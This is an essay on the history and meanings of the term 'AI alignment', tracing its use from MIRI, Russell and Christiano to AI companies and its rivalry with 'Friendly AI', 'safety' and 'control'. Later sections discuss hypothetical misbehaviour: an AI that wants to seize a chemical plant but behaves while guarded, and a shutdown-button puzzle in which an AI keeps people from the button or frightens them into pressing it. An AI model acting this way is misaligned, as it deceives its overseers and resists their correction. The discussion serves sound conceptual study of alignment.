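Another name, "robust and beneficial AI", comes from the title of *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which circulated from January 2015 with an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute. The phrase suited a letter that asked for wide support, because it described aims that were hard to oppose, but it is too long for everyday use and doesn't turn easily into a verb. The institute soon used "value alignment" as well. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, it recommended a grant of $342,727 for Russell's project "Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning". One of the principles from its January 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, is titled "Value Alignment", and the institute introduced it by saying that Russell "helped pioneer the idea".

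By then the phrase had critics outside computer science. *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* (2017), a post on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, reports that when AI researchers were pressed on whose values they meant, they usually meant the user's, whereas Russell had written about humanity's. The post is evidence that researchers were using the phrase two years after the essay but had not agreed on what it meant.

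"AI safety" was the main alternative to "alignment", and it stayed in use. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere, described the subject as a list of practical problems in machine learning. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, used three different names for the field that year.

### How the term spread

On 2 February 2016 Paul Christiano was still calling his site *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*. In November he published *AI “safety” vs “control” vs “alignment”* (Christiano, 2016), which orders the three terms from broadest to narrowest. Safety covers every kind of risk from AI, control means preventing AI systems from pursuing the wrong thing, and value alignment means building systems that share human preferences. Christiano preferred "control" for his own work.

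Christiano later renamed his blog "AI Alignment". Nobody has dated the change exactly, though Dalrymple places it between 2016 and 2018. The present name appears above the post of November 2016, but this doesn't date the change, because renaming a site usually changes the name on old posts too. Christiano has said that Bensinger suggested in an email thread that he replace "AI control" with "AI alignment", and explained the new term as Bostrom's second principal-agent problem, the one between the developers and their AI. This is the best-documented case of one person passing the word to another, and it leads back to MIRI. By 2017 Christiano was inviting funding proposals on "AI alignment", which he defined in *AI alignment topics* as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests".

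Yudkowsky's adoption of "alignment" is hard to date. The usual evidence is his page introducing "AI alignment" as the name of the whole research topic, which is dated 2015 and appeared on Arbital, an explanatory website he helped to create. But Arbital's pages carried no reliable record of when their wording changed, and the Internet Archive first saved this one in late 2017. The earliest firm evidence for the wording is a screenshot showing an edit from January 2017. That month he also wrote "nonaligned AI" into his bet with Caplan. Ten months earlier he had still used "Unfriendly AI" with Caplan, so he probably used both vocabularies for some time.

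MIRI as an institution was quicker to adopt the word. In March 2015 its director described the aim as AI systems "reliably aligned with human interests" in *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, a guest post for the Future of Life Institute (Muehlhauser, 2015). In July 2016 MIRI renamed the agenda "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests", to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning. MIRI announced the second agenda as "*Value* Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" but dropped "Value" before publishing it. In that agenda Taylor and colleagues (2016) wrote of aligning systems "with their designers' intentions". Bensinger says that MIRI preferred plain "alignment" from the beginning, because it didn't want people to mistake the problem of teaching an AI values for the whole subject. The announcement suggests that MIRI didn't follow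 this preference consistently at first.

Dalrymple thinks that the term "really took off" in 2018. In April Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Russell's centre, sent out the first issue of his Alignment Newsletter, a weekly summary of new research. In July the team behind LessWrong opened a test version of the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers from different organisations could discuss technical work, and they launched it fully in October. These names did more to spread the word than a definition would have, because people had to use it whenever they mentioned where they had read something. The older term was still in use. In an April 2018 post about what he meant by "AI alignment", Christiano observed a "tentative consensus" in favour of alignment as an approach to "the control problem", Bostrom's phrase, which he still used for the larger subject.

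AI companies adopted the word next. In November 2018 Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling". Shane Legg, one of its co-authors, had doubted in 2006 that mathematics could guarantee Friendliness. Filan (2021), introducing Christiano on a podcast, said that he had eventually run the "language model alignment team" at OpenAI. Christiano left the company in January 2021, so the team probably had that name by 2020. Dalrymple also mentions that Leike, who had moved to OpenAI, had the title "alignment team lead", and that the company was advertising jobs on the team. This describes OpenAI when Dalrymple wrote, and the titles may have begun earlier.

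According to Dalrymple, Wikipedia's editors followed in April 2020, when they replaced "motivation control" with "alignment" in the article on the AI control problem. The two copies of the article on the site Encyclopedia are consistent with this, but their latest references date from January 2018 and February 2021, which is too wide a gap to confirm the month. None of the 18 works listed in the older copy has "alignment" in its title, whereas 3 of the 52 in the newer copy do: the paper by Leike and colleagues, an article by the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel, and a book by Brian Christian. Most of the other titles in the newer copy don't name the field.

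This is a very small sample, but nobody seems to have published a yearly comparison of how often writers used "Friendly AI", "control problem", "AI safety" and "alignment". A systematic review has since analysed 172 research articles on value alignment, which shows that the subject grew, but not which other term "alignment" replaced. Dalrymple concluded that almost every current use of "AI alignment" descends at least partly from MIRI. The documented steps support this as far as Christiano's use of the term. The link from MIRI to the companies' use of it is plausible but indirect. If Russell did suggest the word in 2014, he shares the credit for much of MIRI's influence.

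Christian's book, *The Alignment Problem*, came out in October 2020, and his old university announced it on 21 October in *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning* (Polhemus, 2020). He had started full-time work on it in 2016, when, as he saw it, people worried about superintelligence and people worried about unfair algorithms were beginning to collide. In an interview, *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), he described his hunch that both groups wanted to make machine learning systems do what we want. He thought this applied as much to a formula with six numbers that recommends who should get parole as to a language model with 100 billion. About half the people he tried this on agreed. His title gave both groups' worries a single name, which MIRI had chosen only for the worry about superintelligence.

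The competition with "AI safety" continued after the book. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, answered the same LessWrong question as Dalrymple. He taught the subject to undergraduates and much preferred "AI safety" because newcomers could tell what the term meant.

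## Why "alignment" displaced the older terms, and what it came to mean

Miller's students could guess what "AI safety" meant, but Yudkowsky thought its plain meaning was too weak. In *AI alignment*, an introduction he wrote for Arbital and revised until January 2017, Yudkowsky (2015) compared the available names. He pointed out that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety", because staying up is part of what a bridge has to do. He argued that researchers likewise should not build a powerful AI first and then look for a way to get good results from it. He objected to "control problem" because it can sound adversarial, as if someone had to wrestle with a rocket already pointed in a bad direction, whereas "alignment" was meant to suggest simply pointing the rocket.

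### The reasons people gave

The bridge comparison is a good argument about how to do the work but a weaker one about what to call it. Engineers have no theory of "bridge alignment" either, and any name for part of a job can suggest that the part is optional. The argument also did not displace "AI safety", which is still in general use.

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who works on the risk of extinction from AI, gives a more practical reason in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*. "AI safety" had come to include keeping self-driving cars from crashing. People also distinguished "short-term" safety, which included fairness and transparency, from "long-term" safety, which included extinction, and this implied that extinction was a distant concern. Around the same time, some of those worried about extinction began to speak of "alignment". Krueger has elsewhere called "AI safety"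 a fairly successful attempt to gain mainstream acceptance, but one that ended with the term diluted, so the same people needed another.

Yudkowsky's complaint about "control" dates back to 2001, when he argued against controlling an unFriendly will. He and Soares repeated it in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, where they wrote that "AI control" sounds like making an AI that wants bad things and then forcing it to do good ones. That is a fair description of how the phrase sounds, but Bostrom meant something broader, since he counted shaping an AI's motives as a way of solving the control problem.

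Paul Christiano switched from "control" to "alignment" because other people disliked "control", though he had no strong feelings about the word himself. His April 2018 post on the meaning of "alignment" noted a small difference between the terms. The control problem covered every way of dealing with an AI that might not share its operator's preferences. Alignment covered only making sure that the AI did share them, which excluded methods such as locking it in a very secure box. People who used "alignment" as a politer synonym were therefore narrowing the subject. When Wikipedia renamed its article "AI Control Problem" as "AI Alignment", an editor likewise pointed out that the text was still written for the older, more general title.

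The objection also didn't persuade everyone. Russell used "the Problem of Control" in the subtitle of his 2019 book, and the later research programme called "AI control" deals with AIs that may be working against their operators, so an adversarial name is accurate.

Rob Bensinger recalls that MIRI dropped "Friendly AI" because it wanted a more neutral, "low-content" term once the field was becoming established. He also says that "Friendliness" made the problem sound as if it were only about giving an AI good values, whereas MIRI had always meant the whole technical job of making powerful systems safe. A reader quoted in Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* (July 2025) remembered that "friendly" and "unfriendly" had meanings far from their plain ones, "which confused people". Zero Powers and Bryan Caplan had both been confused in this way well before the change, which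 supports the reader's explanation.

Academics were readier to adopt "alignment". In 2010 Russell and Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, presented friendliness as Yudkowsky's idea. In the opening chapter of the fourth edition, published in 2020, they introduce the alignment problem in their own voice. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Russell had helped to launch the term. It also doesn't show how much the word itself mattered, because much else had changed by 2020. Bostrom's book had been a bestseller, AI had improved greatly, and companies had hired people to work on the problem. Some neutral name would probably have replaced "Friendly AI" anyway, and MIRI's reasons explain only why it chose this one.

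### Whether the idea changed too

According to Bensinger, MIRI's aims shifted along with its vocabulary. In 2001 Yudkowsky had expected people to build AI in a form they could analyse. His 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, was that AI should act on what humanity would want on reflection, and this seemed the obvious goal. But deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, produced systems that were much harder to understand and direct, and it was advancing too fast for anyone to work out the details of the proposal first. MIRI kept something like coherent extrapolated volition as an eventual goal, but decided that the first powerful AI should do as little as possible beyond preventing other AIs from destroying the world soon afterwards.

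MIRI called such a step a "pivotal act". To keep moral philosophy out of the discussion, its researchers posed the modest task of using an AI to make two strawberries that are identical down to the cells, without causing anything strange or disruptive. People can judge whether this has succeeded without a theory of the good. But the task requires an AI that has enormous power over matter and stops when the job is finished, and someone who could get an AI to do that could probably get it to do other things too. "Aligned" thus came to mean something like "aimable". One critic replied that an AI that reliably carries out a few world-changing tasks for its makers is a superintelligent weapon. Bensinger answered that he meant peaceful tasks, such as speeding up the copying of human minds into computers, and that in any case he now preferred an international halt.

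The documents support part of this story. MIRI's agenda of December 2014 called a system aligned if it reliably pursued "beneficial goals". Bensinger says that by July 2016 the word was shorthand for "aligned with the interests of the operators", and in a talk at Google, which the Future of Life Institute republished in April 2017, Soares spoke of aligning AI with "operators' goals". But the two meanings overlapped. MIRI's unpublished drafts of 2014 already contained the phrase about the intentions of an AI's programmers, and Yudkowsky's Arbital page still defined alignment by "good outcomes in the real world" in 2017. His 2004 paper had also treated choosing an AI's aim and holding the AI to it as separate problems. Deep learning seems to have changed which of these problems MIRI thought urgent, and "aligned", unlike "Friendly", could apply to either.

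Yudkowsky's rocket analogy helped to blur the difference between aiming an AI accurately and getting a good outcome. He defined the field by whether things turn out well, but his analogy was about aiming, and an engineer can aim a rocket accurately at the wrong city. Christiano later cited the analogy as a sign that the word "alignment" had been about aiming all along.

### One harmful order

Suppose the owner of a chemical plant tells an AI to dump toxic waste into a river and hide this from the town downstream. The AI understands that people will fall ill, has no other plans, and does exactly what the owner wants. Is it aligned?

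This machine is not aligned by the standard Russell set in 2014. He wanted machines whose objectives match the values of the human race, and this machine's objective does not include the townspeople's wish to stay healthy.

Christiano's definition leads to the opposite conclusion. An AI *A* is aligned with an operator *H* if "*A* is trying to do what *H* wants it to do". Here *H* is the owner, so the AI is aligned with him, even though it isn't aligned with the town. Christiano wanted a name for the problem of getting an AI to try to do what its operator wants, separate from the problem of deciding which wishes it should carry out. People now call his version "intent alignment".

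By Yudkowsky's Arbital definition, alignment research has failed in this case because someone ran the AI and the result was bad, regardless of the AI's motives. MIRI's narrower 2016 usage would again favour the owner.

Changing the story shows that the definitions differ about more than obedience:

| What the AI does | Objective matches human values (Russell) | Tries to do what the owner wants (Christiano) | Running it turns out well (Yudkowsky) |
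|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons the river because the owner ordered it | No | Yes | No |
| Refuses the order for the town's sake | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is asked to protect the town, tries to, and misjudges the chemistry | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wants to seize the plant, but works harmlessly because guards are watching | No | No | Yes, while the guards are effective |

Christiano had cases like the AI that gets its chemistry wrong in mind when he wrote that "aligned" doesn't mean perfect. In his example, an assistant buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. The assistant is still trying to do what the person wants, and learning more about the person would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. Rohin Shah, founder of the Alignment Newsletter, liked this division of the problem into motivation and competence. He thought an AI with the right motives would still make mistakes, but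 was much less likely to cause human extinction.

Wei Dai objected that the division obscured some urgent problems. An AI that is trying to help might not know how to help people understand their own values, or how to protect them from manipulation by other AIs. It might also give people power faster than their moral judgement could adapt. The division would class these as failures of competence, and readers could easily conclude that they mattered less. Christiano agreed that definitions shouldn't settle research priorities, and he regretted listing "much less urgent" among his reasons for leaving such problems out. But he still wanted different terms for the different problems.

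One of Bensinger's readers found it incongruous to call an AI under guard aligned when it might "desperately crave murdering all of us in its heart" and just couldn't get away with it. Bensinger said that this sounded like a lot of political alliances. He is right that the word allows this, since two countries can be aligned without caring about each other, and mechanics align parts that have no intentions. But an alliance that lasts only while one side is weak is poor protection against a superintelligence, so anyone using the word this way also has to say how long the AI can be kept under guard.

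The three definitions arose partly by accident. Bensinger says that Russell and MIRI had understood "Friendly AI" in moderately different ways, and discovered this only after both had switched to "alignment". Russell had in mind an AI with good goals that deferred to people, while MIRI had in mind good behaviour by any means, including confinement. When Bensinger later suggested "alignment" to Christiano, he first offered it as a synonym for Bostrom's control problem, which also covers confinement. Christiano took it to be about what the AI is trying to do, and has since said that he probably misunderstood.

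Other writers have proposed new words to separate the meanings of "alignment". *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?* uses "aimability" for getting an AI to do what its owner intends, good or bad, and "goalcraft" for choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. In the informal polls it reports, people split about evenly over which of these "alignment" meant. A commenter on *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* similarly divides the work of preventing harmful orders. The commenter assigns alignment research the task of first stopping the AI from doing harm whoever commands it, and "AI ethics" the task of then making sure that only people with good intentions give the commands.

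*The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’* identifies six problems that are all called "the Alignment Problem". They include preventing AI agents from taking over, making an AI's reasoning intelligible, getting AIs to solve problems as specified, and ensuring that AI doesn't erode people's ability to act for themselves. Progress on one need not help with another. For instance, an AI that does everything its user specifies may leave the user with fewer and fewer decisions to make.

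### Alignment and extinction

Many people on LessWrong used "alignment" for any work meant to stop AI from killing everyone. Krueger objected to this in a post on the Alignment Forum. He distinguished three uses of the term:

- getting AI systems to do what we want;
- getting AI systems to *try* to do what we want;
- a new name for "AI existential safety", the effort to prevent AI from causing human extinction, and for the community engaged in it.

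He thought that only the second should keep the name. Most AI research is already about getting AI to do what we want. Using "alignment" to mean preventing extinction suggests that aligning AIs is the only way to prevent it, when treaties and regulation might also help. Alignment might not even be enough. If everyone woke up a million times smarter tomorrow, he wrote, "the world might end by noon", although nobody's intentions would have changed. He also feared that moderately better alignment might mainly increase demand for AI by making it a better product.

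Wei Dai wanted to keep the broad sense, and the Arbital page that defined it predated Christiano's own usage. Christiano at first thought the page came later, but accepted that it was earlier once Dai produced evidence of its date. He still rejected the definition. He argued that almost everyone who works on AI believes their work helps it produce good outcomes, so almost everyone would be doing alignment, including people making AI more capable and people trying to distribute its benefits fairly. In another discussion he called it "an absolutely terrible definition". He thought people should name the problem they want to work on, not define the field as "whatever really actually matters" and then argue that their own problem is what matters.

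Bensinger argues that a loose definition keeps researchers' attention on the result. If they adopt a precise substitute, they may solve a problem that turns out to be irrelevant, or ignore a useful method such as confinement because it falls outside the definition. This is a good reason to remember the larger goal, but it doesn't follow that the goal and the technical problem need the same name. Christiano could work on intentions and still ask every year whether the work was making a catastrophe less likely.

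A writer on LessWrong complained that AI companies had taken over the word "alignment", which was supposed to mean that "the AI does not kill everyone". Christiano replied that "there was no time" when alignment had meant this. Russell had written about the values of the human race, MIRI about beneficial goals, and Bostrom about controlling what a superintelligence would do, all of which involve more than survival. The writer conceded that the term had never referred only to extinction, but maintained that people on LessWrong had usually had extinction in mind.

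Both were right, since one was talking about definitions and the other about motives. When Christiano invited funding proposals on "AI alignment" in 2017, he defined the term to include much more than survival, but he offered the money specifically for work on existential risk, not short-term problems. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, a post written in 2025 or later, Krueger says that people invented the term for the hard technical problem of existential safety. That account fits MIRI well but Russell less well, because he wrote in 2014 that even fairly unintelligent machines working around people would need value alignment.

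Some people who care only about survival have tried "AI notkilleveryoneism", a name nobody could broaden to cover other concerns. Christiano was amused and sympathetic, but he usually just said he wanted to figure out how to build an AI that won't deliberately kill us.

### How AI companies use the word

Krueger says the word "alignment" entered ordinary AI research with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The model had learned only to predict the next word of text from the internet, so it didn't follow instructions. Someone who wanted the French for "apple" could give it a list of English words with their French translations, such as "strawberry" and "fraise", then write "apple" and leave a gap, which GPT-3 would fill with "pomme". This worked only for people who knew how to write text that a translation was most likely to follow.

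A section on misalignment in OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, its model for writing computer code, illustrates the difference between ability and alignment. If a user's code contained subtle mistakes, Codex tended to continue with worse code than it was able to write. It had learned to write what usually comes next, and bad code usually follows bad code, but the user wanted good code.

OpenAI announced its main remedy, InstructGPT, in January 2022. The method has three steps:

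1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. People rank several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model learns to predict their rankings.
3. The first model practises giving answers that the second model predicts people will rank highly.

Human raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. Christiano had helped develop the technique, so it came out of alignment research as well as serving a commercial purpose. Later in 2022 Anthropic published a variant called "constitutional AI", in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, and AI judgements replace many of the human ones. Companies call both kinds of training "alignment".

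According to Krueger, researchers who had been told for years that their subject was nonsense found it central to the industry "almost overnight". But he thinks the meaning of "alignment" changed in the process. He distinguishes getting a language model to do what we want from getting it to *want* to do what we want, since a model can fail just because it doesn't know how. Christiano similarly counts teaching a model to understand instructions better as improving its capability, and training it to follow instructions it already understands as alignment.

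The chemical plant example also applies to a model trained on principles. If the model refuses to help poison the river, it disobeys the owner but does what its developer intended, so it is misaligned with the owner and aligned with the developer. A company that calls the model "aligned" normally means aligned with the developer. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* treats this as the main problem with the word. The essay quotes a newspaper interview in which Bostrom defined alignment by what the people building AI systems "are seeking to achieve", and points out that private companies are the ones building them.

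Official and commercial definitions of alignment are broad. Stanford HAI's *What is AI Alignment?* describes it as getting AI to do the "right thing" even in new situations, not just to follow instructions literally. IBM's *What is LLM alignment?* says alignment will make language models behave predictably and responsibly in the short term and protect against existential dangers in the long term. The training that produces a polite assistant might also restrain a superintelligence, but that needs an argument, and using one word for both goals makes it natural to assume it without one.

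Christiano worried about the opposite confusion. If companies presented extremely cautious and inoffensive systems as successes of alignment, people annoyed by those systems might reject alignment itself. Stephen Casper agreed that this was a danger, but resisted the idea that work on present systems and work on existential safety are largely unrelated.

Yudkowsky and Soares, the word's first users, remain unimpressed by what companies call alignment because they don't expect trained good behaviour to last as AIs become more intelligent. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, they consider a model that has learned not to resist changes to its goals. They think this lesson is especially unlikely to last because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist such changes, as Yudkowsky had explained in 2001.

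A puzzle that MIRI gave to mathematicians illustrates the difficulty. An AI should follow instructions until someone presses a button, then shut down cleanly. It earns a score *U*₁ for following instructions and *U*₂ for shutting down. Suppose it expects 10 points from following instructions and 6 from shutting down. It gains 4 by keeping people away from the button. A programmer can adjust the scale so that shutting down is also worth 10, which makes the AI indifferent to whether the button is pressed. But if a setback in its work then leaves it expecting only 5 from following instructions, it gains 5 by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by frightening them. Nobody at MIRI's workshops found a good solution.

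The puzzle assumes an AI that always maximises a score. Today's models may not do this, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge when they compare the puzzle to a textbook exercise with perfect spheres and no air resistance. It shows why a willingness to accept correction is hard to define, and why good behaviour today is weak evidence of how a much more capable system would behave, but it doesn't show that training must fail. Some contributors to the same forums think intent alignment is more or less happening already, because models have remained well-meaning as companies have trained them harder and made them more intelligent.

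Krueger's complaint doesn't depend on settling this. The confusions he lists all make the situation look better than it is. He points out that developers train a model by trial and error, as one trains a dog with treats, and can't easily tell what goals it has learned. When a company calls its model aligned, he writes, it means that the model appears to the company to be aligned. He calls the problem of knowing whether it really is "the assurance problem" and thinks it may be much harder than alignment. He also notes that no AI has ever been perfectly aligned, so the useful question is how aligned an AI has to be before people can safely give it power, and nobody can answer that.

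### What went with "Friendly"

The word "Friendly" specified who was supposed to benefit. Under Yudkowsky's 2001 definition, an AI that faithfully served a dictator was not Friendly, however well its designers had built it. The same AI can be called aligned, because an AI can be aligned with anyone, including a dictator. Researchers can now work on alignment without claiming that the result will be good for humanity.

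Bensinger reports that Yudkowsky is troubled by the use of "alignment" to mean only getting an AI to do what some particular person wants. Yudkowsky's concern is that idealistic young people may conclude that alignment research is for sober professionals who make AI useful to the powerful, and that anyone who wants AI to be good for the world should go elsewhere. Bensinger therefore wouldn't limit the word to that narrow sense. He suggested admitting that it covers three overlapping projects: making AIs that try to help their users, getting a few difficult tasks done safely, and working out how AI could make the whole future good. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares still described their aim as an AI that is "friendly from the start", with a small *f*.

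The older word had not protected the idea well, though. Almost everyone agreed that AI should be friendly, and the agreement hid disputes about what this required and who would decide. The word "aligned" makes it natural to ask "with whom?", which Hibbard had been trying to get people to ask in 2003. With this term, researchers who disagree about ethics can also work on the same technical problem, and can report that a model has become somewhat more aligned without claiming to have made it good. The narrow sense also makes clear, as Bensinger concedes, that people could use a well-aligned AI to do bad things. Under the old vocabulary such an AI was unFriendly, as was one that nobody could direct at all.

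Neither "alignment" nor "Friendly" settles how much power people should keep. *AI Alignment as a Thought-Terminating Cliche* (2026) attacks a plan it attributes to many people in the field, which is to work out alignment, build a superintelligence, and let it take over the world for our benefit. It argues that talk of alignment hides the last step, in which humans stop running their own affairs. Going back to "Friendly" wouldn't expose that step, because Yudkowsky's mature Friendly AI of 2001 was to be independent of its programmers, and people would have had to rely on its continuing to wish them well.
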